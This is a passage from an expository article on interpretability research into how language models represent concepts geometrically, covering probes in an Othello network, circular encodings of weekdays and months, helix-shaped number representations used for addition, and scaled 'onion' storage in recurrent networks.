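where Δ is the difference of the two token vectors and J(h) is the Jacobian of F at h. At the last layer there is nothing left to compute, so J(h) changes nothing and Δ itself is the direction that matters in every context. Earlier in the network, J(h) can vary with the context, and the effective direction varies with it. A fixed steering vector therefore works only for contexts in which J(h)ᵀΔ stays roughly the same.

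Merullo and colleagues' method measures something close to this. If the Jacobian averaged over eight musicians also works for the others, the nonlinear layers act on that relation almost like one linear map. No theorem yet predicts when this should happen.

Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, while readouts of dates and places stop improving about halfway through. One possible reason is that the last vector only has to predict the next token. A film review's sentiment may not affect whether the next word is "the", so the model need not keep that information in a form that reaches the output.

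### Black or white, mine or yours

Even at a suitable layer, a probe can fail because of how the researcher defines the concept. In the Othello network, linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Given whose turn it is, each label determines the other. Let m be 1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

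| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mover's piece (m = 1) | black | white |
| Opponent's piece (m = −1) | white | black |

The colour is the product of m and t. If the network's vector is the sum of a part for m and a part for t, no linear function can recover the product, because that would require an interaction component. A flat boundary can classify at most three of the four cells correctly, or 75% if they are equally common. (Real boards also have empty squares, so the resemblance to the measured range is loose.)

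Changing a piece from black to white moves the network's vector one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. Piece color therefore doesn't meet the definition of linear encoding, although a separate probe for each player's turns would work. The network tracks whose piece it is instead, probably because a move is legal only if it traps the opponent's pieces. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose a label that doesn't help the network predict moves.

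### Days on a circle

Relabelling doesn't help with cyclic concepts. If "next day" had a direction u, each step from one day to the next would add a positive multiple of u. Seven steps lead back to the starting day, so these multiples would have to sum to zero, which is impossible for positive multiples of a nonzero vector. "Next day" therefore fails the one-direction definition in any network that tells the days apart, because it violates the condition that a concept has two values in a fixed order.

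The output layer rules out a straight line for another reason. If the token vectors for the seven days lay on a line, their scores would rise or fall steadily along it, whatever the context vector. Only a day at one end could then be the single most likely next token, so a day in the middle, such as "Wednesday", never could be. If the vectors are evenly spaced on a circle instead, each day has the highest score when the context vector points towards it.

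Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders into clusters and looked at the subspace that each cluster covers. To exclude shapes that are really several simpler concepts, they call a representation reducible in either of two cases, after any rotation and shift:

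- It splits into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might.
- It mixes parts that are never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would.

Neither description fits a circle well. The GPT-2 clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

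| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 right | 143 right |
| Mistral 7B | 31 right | 125 right |
| GPT-2 | 8 right | 10 right |

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the day's point on the circle to another day's position and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carries most of what the models need for the task. GPT-2 also has circles but can't do the task, so finding a shape isn't evidence that a model calculates with it.

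### A ring or seven separate points

A circle suggests a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They concluded that Mistral can represent times between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and disagreed.

When they combined 22 clock times with the seven days, 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same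 distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the hour by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day, but not on the circle.

Another experiment moved the vector around the circle in equal steps. At layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly. The log-odds identity implies smooth changes near the output, because a smooth path of context vectors always gives smooth log-odds. The layer 2 test is therefore more informative than smoothness near the output, which an earlier study had taken as evidence of a continuous ring.

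Some of the steps at layer 2 may come from the method. Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the average vectors of the seven days, and the points between those averages may be unnatural for the model. They argue that this is a reason not to read meaning into a fitted curve. They also point out that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently.

Their prompts about uncertainty bear on whether vectors are linear in probabilities or in log-probabilities. The vectors stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle, with a radius 21 to 27% smaller at an even split. Under both accounts, an even split between Monday and Tuesday would instead put the vector midway between the two days. The evidence is not conclusive, because a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" describes a varying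 schedule and may not make a model unsure which day it is.

### What a circle refutes

Engels and colleagues separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept is one-dimensional and that a network's vector is a sum of parts, one for each concept present. The circle formed by the days of the week contradicts only the first claim. The paper still calls the days "linear" in the sense that the circle lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Its revised hypothesis treats the network's vector as a sum of parts that each lie in a small subspace, rather than along a single direction.

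The testable part of the subspace version is its second claim, that changing the day adds the same vector whatever else the text is about. Without that claim, the subspace version would rule out almost nothing, because seven points always fit in a six-dimensional flat subspace, however a network arranges them. Trager and colleagues' theorem allows a concept with seven values any arrangement in those six dimensions, so a circle in two of them is consistent with the theory, though the theory doesn't predict it.

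Gupta and colleagues' data provide a test of this. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day and made a version of each for every day of the week. Across excerpts, the vectors for the same day were scattered in the plane of the circle by 0.65 times its radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. But the text before the day mostly moved all seven versions together. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average over its seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23, so the shared movement accounts for almost seven-eighths of the squared scatter. Going from "Monday" to "Tuesday" therefore adds roughly the same vector in most texts, which means there is a direction for this pair of days, though not for "next day" in general.

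Linear probes can still identify the days. The seven points are the corners of a convex shape, so a flat boundary can separate any one day, or a run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, from the rest. Within the plane, it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a probe for those three days would fail even though the network represents them as well as it represents the weekend.

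### Numbers on a helix

Language models can represent numbers by combining a straight line with several circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied the integers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the vector for each number a with nine functions, which were a itself and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a generalized helix, since a line and one circle would form an ordinary helix.

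Adding numbers corresponds to adding their angles on the circles. For 27 + 35, the circle with period 10 places the last digits, 7 and 5, at 252 and 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, where 2 is. So the circle gives the last digit of the sum without carrying. In all three models, the vector at the end of the prompt fits the helix for the answer well, which is evidence that the models add numbers in this way.

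To test whether the helix affects GPT-J's answers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong number and inserted a fitted vector for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the best layer.

| Task | Actual vector | Helix fit | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
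| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works better than a general-purpose summary of the vectors on addition and subtraction, but not on the other three tasks, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

"Plus one" has no single direction on the helix, because each step moves the number around the circles. Number, like day of the week, has too many values for the binary theory. But parts of the helix fit that theory. The circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so evenness is a binary concept with a direction. Size also has a direction, along the straight part of the helix.

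### Where the curves come from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives circles and curves from word co-occurrence, using the same theory that produced parallelograms for words with binary attributes. The new assumption is that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so it is the same for April and May as for October and November.

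Equal differences require equal probability ratios, but under this assumption the ratios are unequal. Moving six months from June to December raises the rate of the neighbouring word "ski", but moving another six months to June lowers it. If the vectors reproduce the statistics exactly, each month's vector has the same inner product with itself, the value for a distance of zero, so all the vectors have the same length and lie on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so the vectors for three or more values cannot all lie on one line.

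An exact circle requires the statistics to follow a cosine. Suppose each day of the week has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0.62 with neighbouring days, −0.22 with days two apart and −0.90 with days three apart. These are the inner products of seven evenly spaced unit vectors in a plane, so two dimensions reproduce all the PMI values.

Real statistics contain more than one wave. For months and years, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance, and the vectors combine waves of increasing frequency. The nth wave has an amplitude of

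√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence decays, measured in half-cycles. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first, and the third about a third as large. The first wave forms the circle, and the others add ripples in further dimensions. For concepts with two ends, such as historical years, the frequencies shift slightly and the curve stays open.

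A linear probe can read the year from a curved representation because of the ripples. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions it uses. A concept with a curved encoding can therefore be read linearly even when the differences between its representations are not parallel.

As with analogies, the circle of months remained after the researchers removed the most direct evidence for it, which was every co-occurrence of two months in the statistics of Wikipedia. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while number words, which have no season, were not.

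The proofs cover word vectors, but the predicted shapes also match vectors inside language models, where context matters more. If a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a rounder circle in later layers. In 2025 Alexander Modell and two co-authors proposed a general account of continuous concepts, such as hues on the colour wheel, which relates the shape of a curve or surface in a network to the structure of the concept. Continuous concepts violate the latent concept theory's assumption that each concept has a finite number of values.

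### Position stored as magnitude

A concept encoded as a circle or helix still has its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe networks in which many concepts share a subspace. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Even the smallest network, with a 48-entry vector, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

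The smallest networks store the token at each position in the same directions but at a different scale. The number 372 similarly stores its hundreds, tens and units digits on one line, and no direction on that line isolates the tens. Reading the tokens requires removing the one with the largest scale first and then working through the rest, which is why Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations.

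They tested three ideas by editing the stored vector to change a token and checking whether the network then repeated the new sequence.

| Entries in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

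Larger networks have a separate subspace for each position, which suggests that positions share subspaces in smaller networks because there are too few dimensions. If each position took 29 dimensions, the most that 30 symbols can need, nine positions would take 261. This is consistent with the separate-subspace account starting to work between 256 and 512 entries, though networks could also represent the symbols in fewer dimensions.

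Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. Whether it is one depends on how linear encoding is defined. The successful edit adds a scaled difference of two token vectors, and the scale depends only on the position. Changing the second token from A to B therefore adds about the same vector whatever the other tokens are, as the definition by difference vectors requires. Linear readout fails, however, because the same directions also encode the tokens at every other position. This failure is consistent with the log-odds theorems, because the stored vector passes through many nonlinear steps before the network has repeated the whole sequence.

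Language models also have to keep track of which word fills which position, but a plain sum of concepts loses the order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine a vector for each word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The network multiplies every entry of the word vector by every entry of the role vector, adds up the resulting grids for all the words, and applies one fixed linear map. In this scheme, replacing one word with another in a given role always adds the same vector, but that vector differs between roles, so a word has a direction for each role instead of one overall.

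If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear function can recover the word in any role exactly. In the smallest recurrent networks, each role is a single number, the scale of its position. Two or more such numbers can't be linearly independent, so a decoder has to extract and remove the tokens one at a time.

McCoy and colleagues found this structure in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though they had fitted it only to sentences with that word in other roles. A formula that gave every combination of word and role an unrelated direction couldn't have predicted those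 cases.
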